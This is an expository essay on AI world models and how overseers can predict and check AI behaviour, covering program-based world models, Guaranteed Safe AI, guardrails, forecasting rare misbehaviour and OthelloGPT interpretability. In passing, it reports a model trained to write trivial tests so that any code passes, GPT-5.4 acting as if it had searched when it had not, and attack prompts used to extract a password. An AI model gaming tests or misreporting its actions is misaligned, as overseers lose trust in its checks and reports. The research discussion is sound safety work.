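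A single program that explains everything becomes hard to find as the world gets more complex. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) uses hundreds of small programs to model two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One program might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that a player who presses left on a platform moves left at a certain speed. Each program defines a probability distribution over the properties of the objects on the screen. If a program has no rule for a property, it treats all values as equally likely, so it doesn't affect the prediction for that property.

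The model combines the programs with a weighted product. For two programs that give a value the probabilities p and q, with weights w and v,

P(value) ∝ p<sup>w</sup> × q<sup>v</sup>.

Suppose one program gives a ball a 90% chance of bouncing and the other gives it 20%. With both weights at 1, the scores are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for bouncing and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for not bouncing, so the combined chance of a bounce is 69%. If the second program's weight drops to 0.5, the chance rises to 82%. Training sets the weights to fit the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights become very small.

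The language model wrote its first programs from fewer than 1,000 frames of each game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then tested the agent on the original games and on altered versions, such as Pong with three balls and three opponents. The agent saw no demonstrations of the altered games, but it had up to 3,000 steps of practice in each.

| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
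|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's agent played Pong about equally badly in the original and altered versions. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only agent to get a positive score, which requires collecting a key. Its world model still predicted the complete next frame correctly in only 31% of test frames from Montezuma's Revenge and 43% from the altered version, although it got 76% and 83% of the individual object properties right.

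The two systems also differ in how much an overseer has to read. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly and fire bullets that do not exist in the game. PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines and represented platforms and ladders properly. A person could spot those bullets in WorldCoder's program within minutes. Auditing PoE-World's more accurate model would take much longer, even though each of the programs that make it up is short.

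WorldCoder has to see the whole state, which robots and office assistants rarely do. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote programs for text environments that hide part of the state, such as the contents of a closed kitchen drawer. Each program keeps an explicit belief, for example a list of what each container holds. After an action, the program updates the belief and uses it to predict the next observation, then corrects the belief when the real observation arrives. An overseer can print the belief at any step without a probe.

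Many different programs can reproduce the same logs, including one that just stores past moves and their results. Bai and colleagues therefore accepted a repair only if it reduced errors on a separate set of recorded episodes. In new episodes across seven environments, agents that looked one step ahead with these programs succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.7% when a language model made the predictions and 74.4% with no lookahead. So the readable programs didn't reduce performance, but they didn't improve it much either.

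A neural predictor matched the wording of the next observation better than the programs did, scoring 0.85 against 0.57, yet agents that used it succeeded only 63.5% of the time. The predictions that matched the wording best were not the most useful for choosing actions. But in every version, a language model proposed the candidate actions and chose among the predicted outcomes, so an overseer who understood the program perfectly would still have to predict the language model's choice.

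### Programs that run but describe the wrong situation

WorldCoder and PatchWorld can test their code against experience, but an agent in an unprecedented situation has only a description. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turn descriptions into formal world models. Each world model had to specify the participants, states, actions, probabilities and observations.

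The researchers had written reference models for nine simple games. The language models produced 135 world models for these games, of which 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The researchers also scored partial agreement from 0 to 1, combining how much of the reference a world model reproduced with how much of the world model the reference supported. The average score was 0.366.

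Most of the errors in these games came from adding things that didn't belong. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's models ran, but they had the lowest average agreement, 0.171. In one bidding game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description explicitly excluded and produced a model with 101 states. In a set of more open-ended scenarios, four of the five language models instead left out things they should have included.

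Small changes in wording also affected the world models. In 14 culturally sensitive scenarios, naming the country lowered structural agreement for four of the five language models, but the results of an automatic checklist of what each world model should contain barely changed. In one case, Llama 3.3 wrote a world model with 8 states when the prompt named India and 16 when it named the United States and a Native American setting. Any safety calculation that uses such a world model, such as whether an action is reversible, could change too.

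The results probably understate what current systems can do. The researchers turned off the language models' reasoning for the games and scored first attempts, and their measure penalises models that are correct but more detailed than the reference. They did not test whether the differences led to worse plans. But even identical requests gave inconsistent results, and only 4 of the 45 pairings of language model and game matched the reference on all three attempts. The fact that a program runs without errors is therefore weak evidence that it describes the right situation. Readable parts are still useful, because a person who knows the rules can find the invented bids by reading the list of actions.

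### Proving safety relative to a world model

Some researchers want to use readable world models to check other AI systems, including ones that nobody can read. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) explains why testing alone may not be enough. A program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin could pass 120 tests and be wrong on the next one. If the program instead follows a known method of multiplication, an engineer can prove that it works for every pair of numbers.

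Worden argues that large neural networks resemble the table and that nobody can safely extrapolate from tests of them. That is too strong as a general rule, because Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster that predicts a language model's answers, at least on questions similar to familiar ones. The argument is stronger for rare and serious failures, because accurate forecasts of typical behaviour offer little reassurance about them.

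*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally the guarantee is a proof, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

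In the warehouse, the specification might be that no trip takes more than 12 steps. The world model lists the two corridors and allows the barrier to be up or down, with no assumption about how often. The verifier checks every case and finds that even the worst one, driving up to a lowered barrier, takes no more than 12 steps. This guarantee covers all three of the earlier robots, even the one that runs on a table, because it does not depend on how the robot decides. For the same reason, it doesn't help the overseer predict which corridor the robot will take.

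Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone managed to build them.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific models made by humans |
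| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly generated with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The safety specification covers every possible world |

Simulators like Dreamer's belong at Level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues place programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The levels therefore rank a model made of separate causal parts as safer than a simulator nobody can read, even if both predict equally well.

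Engineers have already built narrow versions. They write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems, where they know or control the surroundings, and they can guarantee that certain robots avoid collisions. For household robots and medical diagnosis, the 2024 paper only outlines what a solution would contain. In open-ended settings like these, AI would have to write much of the world model, and Djaffal and colleagues' results show that this step was still unreliable in 2026.

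### Theories with probabilities attached

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, makes a related proposal with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world but not pursue goals in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and a second component, the inference machine, uses them to answer questions with probabilities. A theory can consist of causal statements, such as "a lowered barrier turns the light red".

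The system does not commit to one theory. It weights each theory's answer by how probable the theory is, given the evidence. Take two theories about the warehouse, one in which the bulb works and one in which it is dead, with starting probabilities of 90% and 10%. The barrier is down on one trip in five, so a working bulb stays dark on 80% of trips and a dead one on all of them. After ten dark trips in a row, Bayes' rule gives the dead-bulb theory a probability of

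0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 51%.

If the bulb works, a dark light on the tenth trip means that the corridor is open. If the bulb is dead, the chance that the corridor is closed is 20%. The chance that the bulb is dead is 0.51, so the overall chance that the corridor is closed is 0.51 × 20%, or about 10%. An overseer can read this answer and the theories behind it, and see that the robot is now unsure about the bulb. If the robot reported only the 10%, she would not know to check the bulb.

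Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. They expect its probabilities to become more accurate with more computing power, because the training objective has a single best solution. People could ask the Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it did not exist, to stop its predictions from influencing the events they describe.

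The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Worden still described Scientist AI as a proposal in January 2026. Programs like PatchWorld's can keep an explicit belief and update it in small environments, but they keep only one belief at a time, while a Scientist AI would have to spread its probability over many competing theories about the real world.

### When parts interact

Checking each part separately does not tell an overseer how the parts will behave together. In the example of the bouncing ball, neither program gave the 69% that the model predicted. A world model made of 200 programs has 19,900 pairs, and problems can also involve three or more programs at a time.

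Factoring limits this problem within a single step, because two programs can affect the same prediction only if both cover the same property of the same object. But the effects spread over several steps. If a model has ten variables and each has two parents, a variable's value can depend on two variables one step earlier, four two steps earlier, eight three steps earlier, and all ten four steps earlier. To predict that far ahead, an overseer has to run the model forward, as she would with any other simulator, because reading one part is no longer enough.

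When a world model is built from separate parts, an overseer can trace a surprising result to the part responsible. Designers can also add rules about the whole scene. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes in Montezuma's Revenge. With the constraints, the planner succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts at the original game and 4 of 9 at an altered version, compared with 2 of 9 at each without them. The accuracy of next-frame predictions hardly changed, so the constraints seem to have helped by removing the few impossible scenes that ruined long plans.

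### When a label misleads

Suppose a person or an AI writes a function called "corridor_closed" that only checks whether the light is red. The name is accurate while the bulb works, but if the bulb fails, the function returns false even when the barrier is down. An overseer who trusts the name will then misunderstand what the robot's world model represents.

She can find the fault by reading the function's body or by testing it with a lowered barrier and a dark light. Both are much easier with code than with a block of latent numbers. But tests on ordinary logs would not expose the fault, because the light and the barrier always agreed in them, so to find it by testing she has to think of the case where they disagree.

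The names of the inputs are harder to check. Program-based world models usually start from a list of objects that another system has identified. Piriyakulkij and colleagues relied on an object detector that they had to modify by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games. On a real robot, a neural network would set the value of "barrier_visible" before the readable code ran. The network's categories may also differ from people's, a problem known as ontology mismatch.

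### When the world is too rich to write down

Most of the successes so far come from games and small text environments. In PatchWorld's household environment, agents with the code-based model succeeded in only 6% of episodes. The task was hard for every method, but the best one, an agent with no separate world model, succeeded in 17.5%.

Engineers can divide the work so that code covers only what has to be readable. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules and state of a visual world in a program, and a learned video model turns that state into detailed images. An overseer could then read the program to see what is supposed to happen, and the code would not have to specify visual details such as shadows. The method can go from state to images because the program creates the world, whereas a robot in a real warehouse has to work out the correct state from images.

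People are even harder to describe. Worden argues that a guardrail needs a model of the social world as well as the physical one, because many harms depend on how people react. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow for a range of human behaviour and that the verifier could check that the specification holds for all of it. This keeps the model simple enough to read, but it can make the system very cautious. If the model includes the possibility that a worker steps anywhere at any moment, a robot that must never touch anyone may be unable to move.

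They also reply that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate enough world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument for accuracy, but it doesn't show that an accurate model can also be readable. MuZero, for example, plans at a superhuman level with a model whose states have no set meaning.

### Whose beliefs the model contains

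A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. If someone installs a second barrier in the long corridor, the guarantee of 12 steps no longer holds, although the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

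They answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine them. Their design for a self-driving car adds monitors that check the assumptions during the journey and switch to a backup system when an assumption fails. In the warehouse, a monitor could stop the robot as soon as it detected an obstacle in the long corridor. This works only for changes that someone thought to monitor.

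A separate world model may also reveal little about what the AI system itself believes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, since their guarantee is meant to hold even if no one can interpret the system. When the model sits outside the system as a guardrail, an overseer who reads it learns which actions the guardrail will block, but not which of the permitted actions the system will choose or why.

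The gap can remain even when the system writes the model itself. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules for themselves. The agent keeps its current understanding of each game as a Python program, tests the program against past observations and regularly simplifies it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then compared agents that had to keep such a program with agents that only had to keep notes in ordinary language.

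Requiring a program changed the average score by between −7.7 and +4.1 points out of 100 across two language models and two levels of reasoning effort. Agents that also had to simplify the program and check it against every past observation scored highest in all four comparisons, but they used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as agents that kept notes. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, both kinds of agent completed all 183 levels of the public games. A developer who cares only about performance may therefore have little reason to pay for a readable program.

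Rodionov's agents had instructions to use their programs for planning, but nothing forced them to. An agent could write one set of rules and choose its moves on other grounds, so its program is only evidence of what it believed. In WorldCoder, a planner chooses the actions using only the program, apart from an occasional random move, so the agent acts on what is in the code. However, the agent can use only what its language model has managed to put into code.

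## The case for purely statistical predictors

Few researchers argue that a purely statistical predictor, which links inputs to outputs without tracking a state or simulating how it changes, would be the easiest kind of AI system to predict. The best-known defence of this approach concerned performance rather than predictability. According to Quanta Magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on explicit world models in the late 1980s because "the world is its own best model".

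The case for predictability must combine separate results, most of them from research with other aims. Overseers can forecast a system's behaviour by sampling it, without looking inside. A system that never simulates the future may also be less able to make long plans that surprise people. And researchers can read many of the individual rules that trained networks learn.

### Forecasting behaviour by sampling

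If an overseer can draw test situations from the same distribution that the system will meet after release, she can run the system on them and count what it does. Suppose the table-driven warehouse robot makes 10,000 ordinary trips and never drives up to a lowered barrier. If it did so on 0.03% of trips, the chance of seeing no such trip would be 0.9997<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.03%, without knowing how the robot chooses its route.

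OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They used these rates as forecasts and compared them with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, the figure was 92%, compared with 54% for a standard test made of deliberately difficult prompts.

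The forecasts of actual rates were less reliable. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test setup and the real product. A forecast that every rate would match the previous model's was about as accurate overall, but less accurate for most of the rates that changed substantially.

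These results make the lack of a readable world model less of a handicap, but they don't show that statistical predictors are easier to forecast than other systems. Sampling works on any kind of system, including one with a simulator inside, and the GPT-5 models may well contain world models of some sort.

### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to observe

Counting does not work for very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a four-step method for forecasting failures that never occur during testing.

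1. Estimate how risky each query is. The elicitation probability p of a query is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a request 9,999 times out of 10,000, which gives p = 0.0001. The researchers either calculate the probability of a particular harmful reply directly from the model or sample many replies and count.

2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Riskier queries have higher scores.

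3. Fit a line to the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b for high scores, where a is negative. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

4. Extend the line. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Reversing step 2 turns this score back into a probability.

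Suppose the riskiest 1% of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. A straight line in step 3 means that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it shrinks by a third each time, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or 1.7%, which is over 100 times the 10<sup>−4</sup> found in the test.

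Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with queries designed to draw out instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

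The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned (seeking power, for example). The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by an average of 5 percentage points.

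Other researchers are extending this work to different kinds of harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for extreme cases by raising the severity threshold in steps. The method found prompts that made 12 language models consume excessive resources, and estimated how likely such extremes are in ordinary use.

### Do statistical predictors make fewer long plans?

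A planner can surprise its overseers by finding a long sequence of actions that they never considered. A table that maps the current input to an action doesn't compare possible futures, so it can't find such a sequence by searching.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that short-sighted systems are easier to follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus expected future reward, so the agent may learn early steps whose purpose only becomes clear at the end. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass.

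Their alternative trains each step separately. The reward for a step is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The eventual outcome does not affect this reward. Agents trained this way did not learn to write trivial tests. But they also have no incentive to learn good strategies that the overseer cannot understand, so the method may reduce performance somewhat.

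But these agents were language models of the same kind and differed only in their training. Training on one step at a time removes an incentive to plan ahead, and there is a theorem that an agent with only one-step goals need not learn a world model. A system without a simulator could still carry out a long plan. The reactive policy in LeCun's design, for example, could follow a planner's long plans without simulating anything.

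Networks can also learn to plan without a built-in planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that learned to play Sokoban without a built-in world model. Probes found plans in its internal activity that predicted the long-term effects of its actions, and changing those plans changed what it did. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network of a leading chess engine represents good future moves internally, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

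A network that plans is, by definition, no longer a purely statistical predictor, but an overseer can't tell from its design whether it plans. To be sure that it doesn't, she has to examine its internals, and the main appeal of sampling was that she wouldn't have to.

### Readable rules in a game-playing network

Researchers who look inside trained networks sometimes find rules simple enough to write down. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A player must place a piece so that one or more of the opponent's pieces lie in a straight line between the new piece and another of the player's own. OthelloGPT learned from lists of random legal moves, and more than 99% of its predictions are legal.

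The researchers recorded the activity of the network's neurons over 6,000 games. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activity from the board position. The questions were about who held each square, which move came last and which pieces it flipped. No path through a tree had more than four questions. The paths that led to high activity could be read as rules, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is mine".

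In layer 5, one of the two layers where such rules were most common, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons (about 45%) with an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the neuron's average activity. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in this and other layers with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing those neurons made its performance drop sharply.

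They also switched off the neurons whose rules described one particular way for a square to become legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the network's probability for the square at least a hundredfold in 7.7% of positions where that pattern applied, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions other parts of the network kept the probability from falling that far.

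This is good evidence that single rules can be readable. It is weaker evidence about purely statistical predictors, because probes can also read the whole board from OthelloGPT's activity, and researchers dispute whether its rules form a coherent model of the game. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also lack an accurate short description of this kind. They may respond to longer combinations of conditions, or compute something that doesn't follow rules.

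### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

For ordinary language models, the most detailed account of such rules comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. They found that the models use a large collection of narrow rules, rather than memorised answers or a general method like the one children learn at school.

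In Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the question. Neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the model's accuracy. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one of five kinds of heuristic:

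- Range rules respond when a number or the answer lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder rules respond when a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder after division, for example when it is even.
- Digit rules respond to patterns such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- Identical-number rules respond when the two numbers in the question are equal. In subtraction, they favour the answer 0.
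- Multiple-answer rules, found only in division, favour a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

No single rule gives the answer. Here is a simplified example of how three rules could together produce 158, the answer to 226 − 68, if each adds 2 points to every answer it favours.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
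| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 152 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 128 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and scaling the results to add up to 1. A lead of 2 points therefore makes 158 about 7.4 times as likely as any of the other three. If the range rule fails to respond, 158, 128, 98 and 188 all tie at 4 points.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on questions to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other questions. The drop was limited partly because other heuristics still promoted the right answer. When the researchers instead chose a question and switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to it, accuracy fell much further.

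They also compared questions the model got right with ones it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had slightly more relevant rules, not fewer as they had expected, but those rules added less to the score of the correct answer. Even with a complete list of the rules that apply to a question, an overseer could not predict whether the model would answer correctly without also knowing how strongly each neuron responds to that question.

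### Predicting many rules at once

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an earlier report by Jennifer Lin and colleagues (2024), shows why the combined effects of readable rules are hard to work out. It describes a rule that applies when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are occupied. The rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent, even when B4 or C4 belongs to the player. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

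The same kind of rule can have opposite effects in different parts of the network. Lin and colleagues switched off neurons that respond to patterns making a move legal. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the move by an average of 1.5%. In the final layer, it raised the probability by an average of 15%, because the neurons there suppress the move. Knowing only when a neuron responds is therefore not enough to tell whether it makes the move more or less likely.

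A reader of the report by Lin and colleagues objected that a short algorithm could look much like a list of a thousand rules if a network ran all its steps in parallel. Each neuron would perform a small local check, and the order that makes an algorithm recognisable would be gone. Lin and colleagues could not rule this out. If such an algorithm exists, it would give an overseer who found it a much better basis for prediction than the list would.

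Suppose a warehouse robot chooses its route by adding up votes. An unlit signal light gives 3 votes to the short corridor, a visible barrier gives 2 to the long one, and a queue of other robots gives another 2 to the long one. If the light's bulb is dead and the barrier is visible, the robot takes the short corridor by 3 votes to 2. If there is also a queue, it takes the long one by 4 to 3. An overseer who had read only the rule about barriers would expect the robot to take the long corridor whenever the barrier was visible.

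She can work out every case by hand when there are three rules, but 20 yes-or-no cues have more than a million combinations, which makes it much harder to describe in general when the robot will go wrong. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves results of this kind for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several simple models. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can explain every ensemble, even if each model in it has a small fixed size. This holds even for small ensembles of linear models, which add up weighted inputs, but not for small ensembles of decision trees. These results concern the worst case, so a particular network could be easier to explain.

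### When the situations change

Sampling avoids this problem because the overseer never has to combine the rules herself, but she does need to sample from the right situations. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and studied only the effect of having more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its 7,725 queries were paraphrases of 309 originals. The study split them at random, so nearly every original must have had versions among both the test queries and the "unseen" ones.

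In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on harder cases. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

The method can fail when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a language model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the other prompts gives little information about these attacks. The forecasts' average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test set contained only the mildest family of attacks and deployment contained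 the others.

An overseer can't rule out this problem by checking that the two sets of queries look similar. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions of risk scores can be arbitrarily close by standard measures while their worst cases differ by any amount.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model itself to make the forecast more accurate, with a safeguard against making the model riskier. This cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. The result may be the best argument for the statistical approach, because it suggests that developers can train a system to be predictable without making it readable. But the training needs examples of the situations the system will face, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on the kinds of task used in training.

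Melanie Mitchell warns in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a huge collection of heuristics can produce behaviour that looks as if it came from a coherent model, then break down in a sufficiently new situation. For example, a language model that gave almost perfect directions around Manhattan did far worse once researchers blocked 1% of the streets. An overseer who assumed it had an accurate internal map would have predicted its behaviour well until the streets were blocked.

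### A confident mistake

The dead bulb is a shift of this sort. After watching 10,000 trips, the overseer concluded that the robot drives up to a lowered barrier on fewer than 0.03% of trips. Once the bulb has failed, the robot does so on 20% of trips, more than 600 times her upper bound.

Nothing inside the robot reveals the mistake. Suppose its table is a small trained network that gives the short corridor a probability of 99.9% whenever the light is dark. The light was dark on 80% of training trips, so a dark light is the network's most familiar input. After the bulb fails, the network still gives 99.9%, and a detector for unusual inputs does not flag the dark light. The 99.9% reflects how reliably a dark light went with the short route in training, not whether the corridor is open today.

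If a robot with a simulator makes the same mistake, it at least finds a barrier where it had predicted a clear corridor, and engineers can use that mismatch as a warning. The table contains no prediction about the corridor, so the barrier produces no such mismatch.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a similar fault in a driving policy that learns by copying people. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the policy learns to brake only when the light is on. It makes few errors on the recorded drives. But when the policy drives by itself, the light won't come on until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. The policy would have learned better without seeing the light.

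An overseer can still catch the warehouse robot's mistake from outside, by counting its steps. No trip takes 12 steps in normal operation, but after the bulb fails there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten trips will. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can update their forecasts as new queries arrive. Monitoring works well when a mistake only adds a few steps to a trip, but it comes too late if the first mistake injures someone.

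## How to tell which kind of model a trained network contains

The choice between kinds of world model helps overseers only if they can tell which kind a system has. An overseer of a WorldCoder agent can open a file and read its world model. She can learn little from a trained network's design, because some networks without a built-in planner have learned to plan. Ordinary behaviour may not show her which kind it has either, since the three warehouse robots act alike until the bulb fails.

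Researchers have tried three ways to tell which kind of model a network contains. They look for the state in the network's internal activity and edit it, check whether the network responds the same way to different routes to the same state, and train it on something new to see how it generalises. Most of this work uses board games, maps and planets because researchers know the true state at every step.

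### Finding a board inside an Othello network

Much of the debate concerns OthelloGPT, the network in which Singh and colleagues later found readable rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to find out what a network learns about a game from lists of moves alone. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a set of about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

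Memorisation can't explain this. The researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new version on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only weight the numbers in the activity and add them up, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes got about 26% wrong.

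A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so it may have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this concern. The comparison with the untrained network makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity at a given position until the probe's output showed that one piece had changed colour, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer because the network tended to restore the original piece. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits and 2.68 without them. With edits on another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, and it could not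 have memorised the right moves for those boards.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why the linear probes had failed. OthelloGPT represents a piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% when they were "black", "white" and "empty".

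Suppose one number in the network's activity is +1 when a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns +1 means a black piece, and on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for colour gives the number a fixed weight, so it can't reverse the meaning on every other move. An overseer who had tried only linear probes for colour would have concluded that the network had no readable board, even though a linear probe could have read it by testing whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent.

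The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for one square, such as "mine on E6", to the activity in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a piece and 0.02 when they erased one. The network therefore represents the board in parts that can be changed separately, as a compositional world model requires. The edits are not evidence of a simulator, though, because they changed only the current board and the next move.

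Nanda and colleagues found many exceptions to the usual account, summarised by Singh and colleagues, that OthelloGPT first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when fewer squares were empty and each was more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough in endgames. Yet editing the board still changed the endgame predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use its board and also to have shortcuts that bypass it. An edit can show that a representation affects the output, but other mechanisms may affect it too.

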